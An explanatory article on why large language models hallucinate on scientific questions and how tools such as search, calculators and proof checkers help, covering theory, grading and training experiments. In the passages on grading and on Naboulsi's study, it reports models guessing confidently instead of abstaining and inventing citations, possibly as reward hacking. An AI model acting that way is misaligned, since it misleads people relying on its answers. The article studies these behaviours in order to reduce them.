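# Hallucination in large language models on scientific questions, and tool use as a remedy

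## What hallucination is, and what it means for a model to use a tool

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots run on such models, and people ask them scientific questions, such as what temperature a compound melts at, which papers support a claim, or whether a proof is sound. Wrong answers tend to read as well as right ones. Researchers call these plausible wrong answers hallucinations, though they disagree about exactly which errors the word should cover. The most common remedy they propose is to connect the model to a tool, an outside program such as a search engine or a calculator, whose output the model can use when it answers.

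### How a language model produces an answer

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the name DEEPSEEK, which a model may receive as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. The model turns the tokens into lists of numbers, runs a long calculation on them, and ends with a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, often at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text to get the next token.

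The weights, or parameters, are the adjustable numbers in that calculation. DeepSeek-V3, one of the models that Kalai and colleagues questioned, has about 600 billion of them. They stay fixed while the model answers. The model's memory in the weights is whatever it can recall from these numbers without outside help. The model has no list of facts that a person could open and correct line by line.

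Suppose the text so far ends with "Gallium melts at". Many documents give this melting point, so the model assigns most of the probability to tokens for a value just under 30 °C. For a compound described in only one paper, the probability may be spread over dozens of values. The software still picks one, and the sentence is as fluent as the one about gallium.

Training sets the weights in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge collection of text, and after each batch of predictions a procedure shifts the weights slightly to make the tokens that came next more probable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, points out that the text carries no labels for true and false, and the model gets only examples of fluent language. The collection stops at some date, called the model's knowledge cutoff.

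Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then post-train it, using methods that include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model tries answers and the training procedure adjusts its weights to make rewarded answers more likely. The reward may come from people's preferences or from a program that checks the result. During post-training, a model can also learn to call tools and to abstain, which means replying "I don't know".

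### Two definitions of hallucination

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "hallucination" to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Researchers working on automatic summaries then widened it to cover any passage that the source document did not support, even if the passage was true. When people began asking models questions without supplying a document, many researchers widened it again to include fluent but false statements about the world.

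Two definitions of hallucination are now in use. Kalai and colleagues and OpenAI both use the word to mean a plausible falsehood. Others use it to mean a statement that is not supported by the information available to the model. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) takes this second view, and says that a model hallucinates when its output is inconsistent with its training data or its input text. It treats the truth of the output as a separate property, factuality.

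The two definitions can classify the claim "Saturn has 146 known moons" differently. The claim was correct until 11 March 2025, when the Minor Planet Center, which registers such discoveries, added 128 moons and brought the total to 274, according to EarthSky's *128 new Saturn moons just announced. Incredible!* (2025). The count has since reached 285, according to Space.com's *Astronomers keep finding new moons of Jupiter and Saturn*. A model whose training text ends in 2024 may well answer 146. That answer is a hallucination under the first definition because it is false, but not under the second, because the model has faithfully reproduced what it learned. Bang and colleagues make the same argument about a model with a September 2023 cutoff that names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics.

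An answer can also be true but contradict the source it cites. If a model states that Saturn has 285 known moons and cites the EarthSky article, the number is right, but the article gives 274. This answer would pass a test that checks only truth but fail one that checks the citation.

According to Liu and colleagues, such definitions differ mainly in what they take as the truth and in which source takes priority when two conflict. Judging whether an answer is true requires a reliable answer key, which is hard to find at the edge of a science. Fidelity to the training data is hard for outsiders to judge because they can rarely inspect that data. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test that separates invented references from misreported ones, avoids this second problem by making the model cite its sources, which a checker can then read.

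Either fault can harm someone who relies on an answer for scientific work, so a workable definition has to include both. A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false, or that its cited source does not support. Both answers about Saturn are hallucinations under this definition.

### The errors that occur on scientific questions

The simplest error is a false fact, such as the statement that gallium melts at 80 °C. A wrong number can look the same but come from faulty arithmetic. A quarter of a mole of table salt weighs about 14.6 grams, but a model may use the right formula and atomic masses and still write 16.4 because it multiplied incorrectly. A calculator can correct the multiplication but cannot supply a melting point, so the two errors need different remedies.

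In a faulty derivation, at least one step does not follow. A model might derive the usual formula for the period of a pendulum, which holds only for small swings, and then apply it to a pendulum that swings 90 degrees to either side. Every line would look familiar, but the calculated period would be about 15 per cent too short.

Two further errors concern citations. In a reference failure, the cited work does not exist or its details are wrong. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes these two cases. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's own doctoral dissertation, they got three different titles, with the years 2002, 2005 and 2007. The dissertation exists, but none of the titles or years was right. *CiteAudit* (2026) adds faults that are harder to notice because the reference can still look complete, such as the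 wrong journal or conference, or a DOI (the permanent identifier of a publication) that belongs to another paper.

A content failure is harder to catch, because the cited work exists and only the claim about it is wrong. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts these failures into nine categories, which apply to human authors as well as to models. In one example, the source reports side effects in 30 per cent of participants and the citing sentence reports 50 per cent. In another, a treatment that affected symptoms is cited as having had no effect. A reader with the right passage open can spot either error at once. Other categories take more understanding to spot, such as when the citing sentence extends a finding about Twitter to all social media, or when the source supports half of the sentence and doesn't address the rest.

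Researchers disagree about whether all of these are hallucinations. Fan and colleagues exclude reasoning errors, such as "1+1=3", because they see them as reflecting a different ability from staying within what one knows. On that view, the slip with the salt and the misuse of the pendulum formula would not count. Kalai and colleagues use a broader definition. They count it as a hallucination when a model says DEEPSEEK contains 2 or 3 Ds, although they attribute the error to a model poorly suited to counting letters, not to a missing fact. The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) uses a still broader definition that includes "procedural hallucination", in which every statement is correct but the model reached it by flawed reasoning or without evidence in its training data.

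Two studies can therefore report different hallucination rates for the same answers. Under the working definition above, a wrong product or a false step in a derivation counts as a hallucination because the model presents a false statement as true, but a correct answer that the model reached by luck does not count.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose someone asks a model with a web search tool how many known moons Saturn has. OpenAI's *function calling* guide and Anthropic's *How tool use works*, both written for software developers, describe essentially the same sequence of steps for using a tool.

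1. **Description.** The application, meaning the program through which the person reaches the model, adds a description of the tool to the text the model reads. It contains a name, say `search_web`, a sentence on what the tool does and when to use it, and the inputs it accepts, in this case a line of search terms.
2. **Request.** The model starts to produce tokens. They may form a direct answer, from memory and reasoning alone. They may instead form a tool call, a short structured record with the tool's name and the input `{"query": "number of known moons of Saturn"}`.
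3. **Execution.** The application recognises the record and runs the search. "The model never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic puts it; it produces the request, and other software does the work.
4. **Result.** The application adds the search engine's output to the text. Here that might be an extract from the Space.com article, which gives the totals for Jupiter and Saturn as 101 and 285.
5. **Answer.** The model continues the longer text. With the extract in view, the tokens for 285 should be far more probable than those for 146, and the model writes that Saturn has 285 known moons. It may also request another search first, in which case steps 2 to 4 repeat.

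A tool call changes the text that the model continues, but not the model's weights. The model still generates the final answer token by token, in the same way that it would have generated 146. The answer can therefore be wrong even when the tool works perfectly. The model may skip the call or search for the wrong thing. It may mistake Jupiter's total, 101, for Saturn's, which would be a content failure if it cites the article. The search may also return a page from 2024, when 146 was correct.

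### Families of tools

Different tools address different errors:

| Tool | What the model sends | What comes back | Error it is meant to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of the web or the scientific literature | Search terms | Titles and extracts, sometimes full papers | False facts, reference failures and, if the model reads the relevant passage, content failures |
| Database, for instance of chemical compounds or proteins | The name or identifier of an entry | The stored record | False facts, especially rarely mentioned ones |
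| Calculator or code execution | An expression or a short program | The computed result | Wrong numbers |
| Simulator | A description of a physical system and its starting state | The computed behaviour of the system | Wrong numbers and predictions where no simple formula applies |
| Proof checker | A proof in a formal language | Acceptance, or the place where the proof fails | Faulty derivations |

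The families of tools also differ in how reliable their output is. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) contrasts web search, whose results vary and may contain irrelevant or misleading text, with a calculator, whose output is unambiguous. A model can still go wrong with a calculator, because it must first work out which calculation the question calls for.

Proof checkers give the strictest guarantee. The best-known is Lean, a programming language in which people can write mathematical arguments precisely enough for a computer to verify (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Lean tests whether each step follows from the definitions, the assumptions and earlier results, which is a far more stringent test than asking a second language model whether the argument looks convincing (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most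 famous problem in maths*). Lean cannot tell whether the formal statement is the one the mathematician had in mind, so a person still has to check that.

### The three conditions that studies compare

Most studies measure what a tool contributes by testing the same model on the same questions under two or three of the following conditions. In the first, the model has no tool and must answer directly. In the second, it must call the tool before answering. In the third, it reads the tool's description and decides whether to call it. Wu and colleagues name these conditions No Tool, Always Tool and Self-Decision. Developers can create them by setting one option in OpenAI's software to "none", "required" or "auto", respectively.

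A researcher needs the scores from the first two conditions to judge the model's own choice in the third. A model needs the tool if its direct answer is not good enough. The utility of the call is the score with the tool minus the score without it. It can be negative, for instance when a search turns up a misleading page and the model abandons a correct answer. The model with the 2024 cutoff needs a search for Saturn's moons but probably not for the melting point of gallium, where calling the tool would be tool overuse. Anthropic advises developers against tools where the model can answer from training alone, because every call adds at least one round trip between the model and other software.

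### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on why models hallucinate and how much tools help, and none can replace the others. Mathematical proofs derive minimum error rates from assumptions about training, but do not show how closely real models fit those assumptions. In training experiments, researchers change one thing in a model's training and observe the effect. This is the best way to establish a cause, though the experiments usually involve small models or artificial facts. Tests of finished models, with and without tools, measure how often a particular model errs on particular questions, but they seldom explain why, and their results soon become outdated. Audits of published papers count the errors that authors and reviewers missed, but can rarely establish which model produced them or whether it had a tool. Researchers can also examine a model's hidden states, the lists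 of numbers it computes at each point in a text, and train a small classifier, or probe, to predict from them whether the model will answer correctly. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain this information, but not whether the model uses it in choosing to answer, abstain or call a tool.

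## Mathematical results on why language models guess

Kalai and Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that, under certain assumptions, a model that predicts text well must also produce falsehoods, even if every statement in its training text is true. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended the proof to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They also argued that later training fails to remove the problem because most tests of language models give no credit for abstaining.

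### Facts that no rule predicts

The original proof concerns facts that nobody could work out from other facts. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a post reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. If the post is missing from a model's training text, the model can't tell the true report from a false one saying she had a salad. By contrast, a model can learn the rule behind an inequality such as 17 < 252395 and apply it to numbers it has never encountered. In science, the date a journal received a manuscript is a similarly arbitrary fact. Many journals print it on the first page of the article, but nobody could work it out from the rest of the article.

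The setting otherwise makes the model's task easier. The training documents are independent samples from a fixed source, each contains at most one such statement, and every statement is true. Kalai and Vempala then assume that plausible falsehoods far outnumber truths, and that the training text doesn't help identify which of the statements missing from it are true.

Kalai and Vempala also assume that the model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which she forecasts a 30 per cent chance. For a language model, they group together all the statements it produces with about the same probability. The model is calibrated if each group is as common in real text as in the model's output. This is a weak requirement, since even a useless model that produced every possible statement equally often would meet it.

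Now suppose that 20 per cent of the statements in future text will not appear in the training text. Roughly 20 per cent of a calibrated model's output must then also be statements that are not in the training text. Almost all possible statements of this kind are false and the model cannot distinguish the true ones, so almost all of that 20 per cent will be false.

Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much a collection of text lacks, which I. J. Good published in 1953. If a statement taken at random out of the collection appeared only once, the remaining collection no longer contains it. The chance of this is the share of statements that appear exactly once. Because the next new statement comes from the same source, it has about the same chance of being absent from the collection.

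Kalai and Vempala's bound holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent over the random choice of training text:

hallucination rate ≥ *M* − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

Here *n* is the number of training documents, and *M* is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by *n*. Miscalibration runs from 0, for a calibrated model, to 1. The last term is tiny for any modern training collection, but the third can be large. For a date, which has 364 wrong values for each right one, the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, which makes the bound very weak. The bound is useful only for statements with far more false versions than true ones, such as a full report of who ate what, where and why.

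Kalai and Vempala also describe a calibrated model whose hallucination rate is no higher than *M*. It memorises its training text and fills the rest of its output with random unseen statements. A much higher minimum therefore cannot hold in general.

The formula above also depends on the assumption about clues, which requires that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and, on average, equally common in future text. If only the first condition holds, the third term grows in proportion to the number of training documents. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this weaker version becomes vacuous once the training collection is large enough relative to the pool of unseen statements. It also distinguishes the conclusion that a calibrated model hallucinates at all from the stronger conclusion that it does so at about the rate of the missing facts. A user would need the stronger conclusion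 to know how often to expect an error.

### From producing statements to judging them

Kalai and colleagues derive a more general bound using a reduction, which is a proof that one problem is at least as hard as another. They compare producing only valid statements with the seemingly easier task of deciding whether a given statement is valid.

Call the set of valid statements *V* and the set of plausible errors *E*, and write |*V*| and |*E*| for the number of statements in each. The yes-or-no test is half and half. One half consists of statements from the training distribution, all of them valid, and the other half consists of errors picked at random from *E*. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement as valid if it would produce that statement with a probability above 1/|*E*|, and rejects it otherwise. The misclassification rate is the share of the test it gets wrong.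 Then, for any model:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

The error rate is the probability that the model produces a member of *E*. The quantity *δ* (delta) measures miscalibration at a single point. It is the difference between how often the accepted statements occur in the model's output and in the training distribution.

The factor of 2 appears in both ways the model can fail the test. First, the model may accept an error. Each error makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model produces an accepted error with a probability above 1/|*E*|, so it counts at least twice as much in the error rate. Second, the model may reject valid statements. Suppose the rejected statements make up 30 per cent of the training distribution, and so 15 per cent of the test. If the model is calibrated, about 30 per cent of its output also falls below the threshold. Very little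 of that output can be valid, because it includes at most |*V*| valid statements, each with a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest is false, so the error rate is again about twice the misclassification rate.

For facts that the model has no basis for judging, the misclassification rate is near one half, so the error rate is near 1. The argument does not depend on the network's design or on whether it produces one token at a time.

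Pretraining tends to keep *δ* small. Suppose the accepted statements made up 70 per cent of real text but only 60 per cent of the model's output. Raising all their probabilities by the same factor, and lowering the rest to compensate, would improve the model's predictions. Pretraining keeps adjusting the weights as long as this yields such improvements.

### A worked example with dates

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues turn the reduction into a formula that one can fill in. It covers questions with a single right answer, to which "I don't know" is also an acceptable reply. With a probability of at least 99 per cent:

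error rate ≥ *s* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

*N* is the number of training examples, and ln *N* is its natural logarithm. The singleton rate *s* is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training text, divided by *N*. |*E*| is now the number of wrong answers to a question. If that number varies between questions, |*E*| is the smallest one.

Suppose a training collection contains 100 million statements of the day and month on which a journal received a paper. Twenty million concern little-cited papers, whose dates are each stated only once. The other 80 million give the dates of 16 million better-known papers, five times each. The singleton rate is 20 million out of 100 million, or 0.20. Each paper has 364 possible wrong dates, so the second term is 2/364, or about 0.005. The third term is about 0.015. For a calibrated model, *δ* is zero, so the error rate is at least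 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18 per cent. With the same proportions but only a million statements, the third term would rise to 0.118 and the minimum error rate would fall to about 8 per cent.

In the proof, the model may remember all 20 million rare dates perfectly. It errs on questions about papers that the training text never mentioned, and the rare dates serve only to estimate how many such questions there will be. Real models also forget facts that appeared once in training, because their weights can hold only so much, and the formula leaves out the resulting errors.

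The 18 per cent figure also applies only if people ask about papers in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. A researcher who asks only about papers missing from the text would get a wrong date 364 times out of 365 from a model that always answers. The singleton rate is also a share of statements rather than papers, and in this example 56 per cent of the papers appear only once.

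Invented references are poor evidence for the theorem, even though they are the best-known hallucinations in science. Kalai and Vempala point out that even a paper nobody cites tends to appear on its authors' CVs, on university pages and in several indexes. Its title and year therefore occur more than once, except perhaps in the first days after publication, so the theorem does not imply that a model must invent them. Kalai and Vempala suspect that the cause is instead the limited capacity of the model's weights. That limit or later training may explain why invented references are common.

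Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, studied how facts seen once, miscalibration and hallucination are related in practice. They considered treating the bound as an equation and estimating its coefficients, but the coefficients varied greatly with the type of model, its capacity and the data, so they report only a qualitative relationship. The bound is therefore better for explaining why rare facts are hard than for predicting a particular model's error rate.

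### Laws and calculations

Many scientific questions, such as what the period of a small pendulum swing is, have answers that follow from a rule. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate on such questions, and leave them out of their theorem.

The 2025 reduction by Kalai and colleagues includes errors caused by poor models. Their example is the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which chose each word by looking only at the previous two. Such a model must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" in the same way, because the previous two words are "out of" in both. If the two openings are equally common and the choice is between "her mind" and "his mind", the model will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

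Modern models can fail for a similar reason, but a better model can avoid the error. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, but DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. Calculating a minimum error rate for a modern model requires knowing the best misclassification rate that any setting of its weights could achieve. Kalai and colleagues work this out for the trigram model but not for a modern one. They also list causes of error that they don't quantify, including mistakes in the training text and questions unlike anything in it. The proofs therefore provide no estimate of how often a model will misapply a law or make a multiplication error.

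### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

Other proofs use no statistics and conclude that no computer program could avoid hallucination altogether. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, prove this with the diagonal argument that Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) gives a compact version. It lists every possible model and every possible question in order, then defines the truth so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli extend the argument to show that every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

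The proof's weakness is that it constructs a ground truth specifically to make the models fail, and it gives no reason to think that questions about compounds or moons behave this way. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) asks whether this inevitability matters in practice. It draws a comparison with ordinary computing, where no computer can handle every mathematical function, and infinitely many are out of reach, but computers are still useful for many others.

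Kalai and colleagues object that a program can avoid hallucination entirely by declining to answer. For example, a program could look up the answers to a fixed set of questions in a database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, use a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8, and say "I don't know" to everything else.

A program that avoids errors by abstaining is of little use if it answers few questions. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) studies how much such a program could answer. Imamura notes that Alonzo Church and Alan Turing settled the case without abstention long ago. No program can decide, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop, so one that had to answer yes or no every time would sometimes be wrong. A program that may abstain can avoid wrong answers, but its coverage, meaning the set of questions it answers, is limited.

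In a formal theory of arithmetic with both addition and multiplication, some sentences have a proof, some have a disproof, and some have neither. Imamura shows that no program can answer yes to every sentence with a proof, answer no to every sentence with a disproof, and always finish. A program that always finishes and never errs must therefore abstain on some sentences that have a proof or a disproof. A program could instead search through all possible proofs, but it would search forever on a sentence with neither. A model that calls a proof checker is still a computer program, so the limit also applies to it.

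This result is stronger than the diagonal argument because it concerns real mathematical questions and the reply about abstention does not refute it. But it is a worst-case result, and Imamura states explicitly that it gives no estimate of how often hallucinations occur. The limit does not apply to simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition alone. For most scientific questions, the practical issue is how many questions a model must leave unanswered to make fewer errors.

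### Models after fine-tuning

The statistical theorems have less obvious implications for the chatbots people use, which have been through post-training. The 2025 bound holds for any model, however it was trained, but it weakens as *δ* grows, so it does not constrain a model that is poorly calibrated enough. For example, if a model answers "I don't know" to every question, while the training text does so for 5 per cent of them, its *δ* is 0.95 and the lower bound on its error rate falls below zero.

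Post-training seems to reduce calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce two charts from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's confidence closely matched how often it was right, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning. The charts cover only one model, and choosing among four options differs from writing free text. Still, the result supports Kalai and colleagues' conclusion that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models".

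Losing calibration can accompany either a fall or a rise in hallucination. Kalai and Vempala stress that post-training can lower the hallucination rate while making the model less calibrated. This would happen if it taught a model to abstain more often than people do in writing. In a talk on his work with Kalai and colleagues, Vempala described the opposite case, in which post-training penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error and so pushes the model towards confident guesses. The theorems do not determine which of these happens, because it depends on what developers reward.

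### Why guessing pays on most tests

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with a probability *c* of being right has an expected score of *c*, and abstaining scores zero, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. A model that picks a random date for a little-cited paper will gain a point about once in 365 attempts and lose nothing on the others. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its marking scheme may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

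They propose telling the model the rules in advance. Each question would come with a confidence threshold *t* and an instruction to answer only if the model is more than *t* confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score of an answer is then

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *c* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.5 the penalty is 0.5/0.5, or 1 point. For *t* = 0.75 it is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2 points for this case, which is a slip: a penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile from a confidence of two thirds.) The table gives the expected score of an answer under each rule.

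| Chance that the answer is right | No penalty | *t* = 0.5, penalty 1 | *t* = 0.75, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 |
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

A model that is 60 per cent sure should answer when the threshold *t* is 0.5 and abstain when it is 0.75. Some exams for people have used similar penalties, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want the rule stated in the instructions because one model can then do best at every threshold by adjusting when it answers. They also want established tests to adopt the rule, because they expect a few specialised hallucination tests to have little influence while the main rankings still favour guessing.

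In OpenAI's post about the paper, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's older models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The earlier model, o4-mini, got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, and abstained on 1 per cent. The later model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and abstained on 52 per cent. A ranking by correct answers alone puts o4-mini ahead, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

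If each wrong answer loses 1 point, the order reverses. Per 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score 22 − 26 = −4 and o4-mini would score 24 − 75 = −51, both worse than the 0 a model would get by always abstaining. Even gpt-5-thinking-mini, the more cautious of the two, was right on only 46 per cent of the questions it answered, below the 50 per cent needed to break even. However, neither model was told of a penalty, and they differ in more than how readily they guess. The comparison shows that a ranking by accuracy can hide a large difference in errors, but it is not evidence that grading made o4-mini guess.

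### Whether different grading would change behaviour

Grading affects a model's behavior only if developers choose training methods that raise the score or train directly on similar rewards, because a test score does not itself change the model's weights. Developers plausibly do so, but Kalai and colleagues offer no experiment in which changing the scoring produced a model that hallucinated less.

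Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, makes the related criticism that Kalai and colleagues name two causes of invented references but do not separate them empirically. A model may invent a reference because it cannot recall the real one, or because training has rewarded answers that look well supported. Naboulsi put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve versions of openly available models, saved at different stages of training. Some questions had well-known sources, some obscure ones, and some none. He registered his predictions in advance.

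The rate of invented citations rose from 4.8 per cent before post-training to 56.7 per cent after it. The change caused by an explicit request for citations was also 47.8 percentage points higher in the post-trained versions than in the base models. Missing knowledge alone is hard to accept as the explanation, since the request does not change what a model can recall. But Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be concentrated on the questions that most encourage inventing a source, and it was not. The models may also have been following the instruction to cite something. His verdict on reward as the cause is "possibly, but not proven", and he adds that a proof would require changing the reward during training.

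In Naboulsi's experiment, the abstention rate stayed near zero even when models were allowed to abstain. He contrasts this with Ren and colleagues (2026), who used prompts that discouraged shortcuts and allowed abstention, and saw the abstention rate rise from 0 to 27.3 per cent in leading models of that year. Naboulsi's models were smaller, with 8 to 72 billion parameters. The kind of instructions that Kalai and colleagues propose may therefore work only on models that can already follow them.

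Users' preferences can also encourage models to guess, as tests do. Imamura cites experiments by Nirman and colleagues (2024) in which many users preferred confident falsehoods to an admission of ignorance. A developer who trains on users' ratings could end up rewarding guesses even if every published test penalised them.

### Models that can look things up

The theorem about arbitrary facts concerns what a model can produce from its training. If a search returns the first page of an article, the date the journal received it is no longer an unseen fact. Kalai and Vempala see their result as justifying the use of a database of facts, even one built entirely from the training text. They also find no clear statistical reason for a model to make errors about a document it has been given, since it could check its answer against the document.

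The argument about grading applies with or without a tool. Suppose a search finds the right article for 90 of 100 questions and the model copies each date correctly. On the other 10, guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining if the test doesn't penalise wrong answers, though nearly all the guesses will be wrong. With a threshold of 0.5, the model would do better to abstain on all 10. Kalai and colleagues make this point under the heading "Search (and reasoning) are not panaceas", and add that a search may not help with errors such as miscounted letters. Neither proof models the decision to call a tool, so neither predicts when a model will search rather than answer from memory.

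## Training experiments on memorising facts and looking them up

The proofs depend on assumptions about the training text. In a training experiment, researchers usually write that text themselves, so they know which facts it contains and how often each one occurs.

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, compared two ways of training a model to answer questions about people. The model either memorises the answers in its weights ("in-weight learning") or learns to request them from a database ("in-tool learning").

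### How many facts fit in the weights

Houliston and colleagues treat a fact as a name, an attribute and a value, such as "Thierry de Sienne, birthplace, Germany". Their capacity theorem rests on counting. Three unrelated yes-or-no facts have 8 possible combinations of answers. A type of model that could memorise any of the 8 needs at least 8 different settings of its weights, which takes 3 bits. In the same way, *P* weights of *b* bits each have 2 to the power *bP* possible settings, and each possible database needs a setting of its own. It follows that

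*P* ≥ (number of names ÷ *b*) × (sum over all attributes of log₂ of the number of possible values)

The database in their experiment gives each person a birthplace (7 possible values), a birth date (16,800), an address (213) and an occupation (100). The four facts about one person therefore take about 31 bits to store. Storing them for 10,000 people takes about 312,000 bits, or at least 19,500 weights of 16 bits each. If the facts are arbitrary, no training method can reduce this minimum, which doubles when the number of people doubles.

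To see how close real training comes, Houliston and colleagues trained small models of 2,000 to 600,000 weights from scratch. For each size of database, they looked for the smallest model that answered at least 95 per cent of the questions correctly. Over ten runs, each additional fact required about 8 more weights. An average fact in this database takes 7.8 bits, so the models stored roughly one bit per weight.

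Smaller models were enough to memorise the facts when the facts followed patterns. For example, when members of a family were more likely to share a birthplace, address and occupation, the family name helped predict all three.

### Looking facts up with a model of fixed size

Houliston and colleagues prove that a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) with at most eight layers can answer questions about any number of people if it can query a database. Their construction identifies the attribute from the fixed words around the name ("Where was ... born?"), writes the matching start of a query, and copies the name into it. When the database returns the value, the model copies it into its answer. The number of weights grows at most with the square of the number of attributes and does not depend on how many names or values there are.

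The proof shows that such a model exists, but not that training would produce it. In the experiment, training did produce something similar once the database was large enough. With fewer than about 1,000 facts, models with access to the database still memorised the facts. When Houliston and colleagues gave these models a new database, they did worse than a program that answers every question with the same value. Above about 1,000 facts, the models learned to write queries and could also query new databases. The model size needed then stayed nearly constant as the number of facts grew.

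This is good evidence that storage stops being the limit when a model can look things up, but it is little evidence about searching the scientific literature. The database in the experiment was always right and held exactly one value for each question, and the questions came in fixed wordings. The task resembles asking a chemical database for a melting point, not asking whether the published evidence supports a claim. Houliston and colleagues list the restriction to structured databases as a limitation. A 2026 version, *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*, keeps the main results. In the slides for a talk also titled *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, Odonnat (2026) gives its venue as a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR and concludes, "Better to learn to use tools than to memorize facts."

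### Memorising sums or checking them

Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025), in *T1*, apply a similar argument to arithmetic. They consider a model that must judge whether *a* + *b* = *c*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers below some limit *M*. There are about 2*M*³ such statements, or 2 billion for *M* = 1,000. According to their analysis, to be almost always right, a model trained on labelled examples must retain an amount of information about them that grows with *M*³. With a tool that checks the sum, it need not retain any.

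The comparison exaggerates how hard addition is without the tool. A complete table of sums needs only one entry for each pair of *a* and *b*, or a million entries for *M* = 1,000, and a program that adds digit by digit needs no table. The *M*³ figure applies only to a learner that treats every statement as unrelated to the others. The figure of zero holds only if the model uses the tool correctly every time.

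Kang and colleagues also tested two Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion weights, on checking calculations with more and more three-digit numbers. The smaller model's accuracy fell sharply as the calculations grew longer, and letting it write and run code removed most of the loss. The larger model stayed accurate without code by writing out its reasoning. It had presumably learned a procedure for adding rather than memorised the answers, since even three three-digit numbers allow 729 million combinations.

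### Measurements of capacity

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) made the best-known measurement of how much information a model can store per weight, in *Physics of Language Models*. They generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people, trained models of many sizes on them, and calculated the least information a model must contain to recall the facts as accurately as it did. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored about 2 bits per weight, almost regardless of their design. With 100 appearances, this fell to 1 bit for the GPT-2 design and somewhat less for two newer designs.

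The amount a model memorises per weight varies with the training material. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), small models trained on random labels memorised about 0.8 bits per weight. Morris and colleagues (2025) found about 3.6 bits per weight with random sequences.

| Experiment | What the models memorised | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 presentations | Invented biographies | 2 |
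| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 presentations | Invented biographies | 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences | 3.6 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.8 |
| Houliston and colleagues (from their 8 weights per fact) | Invented personal records | about 1 |

At 2 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. On this estimate, a large model has room for textbook science. The difficulty is getting rare facts into the weights, because a detail from a little-cited paper may appear in the training text only once rather than 1,000 times.

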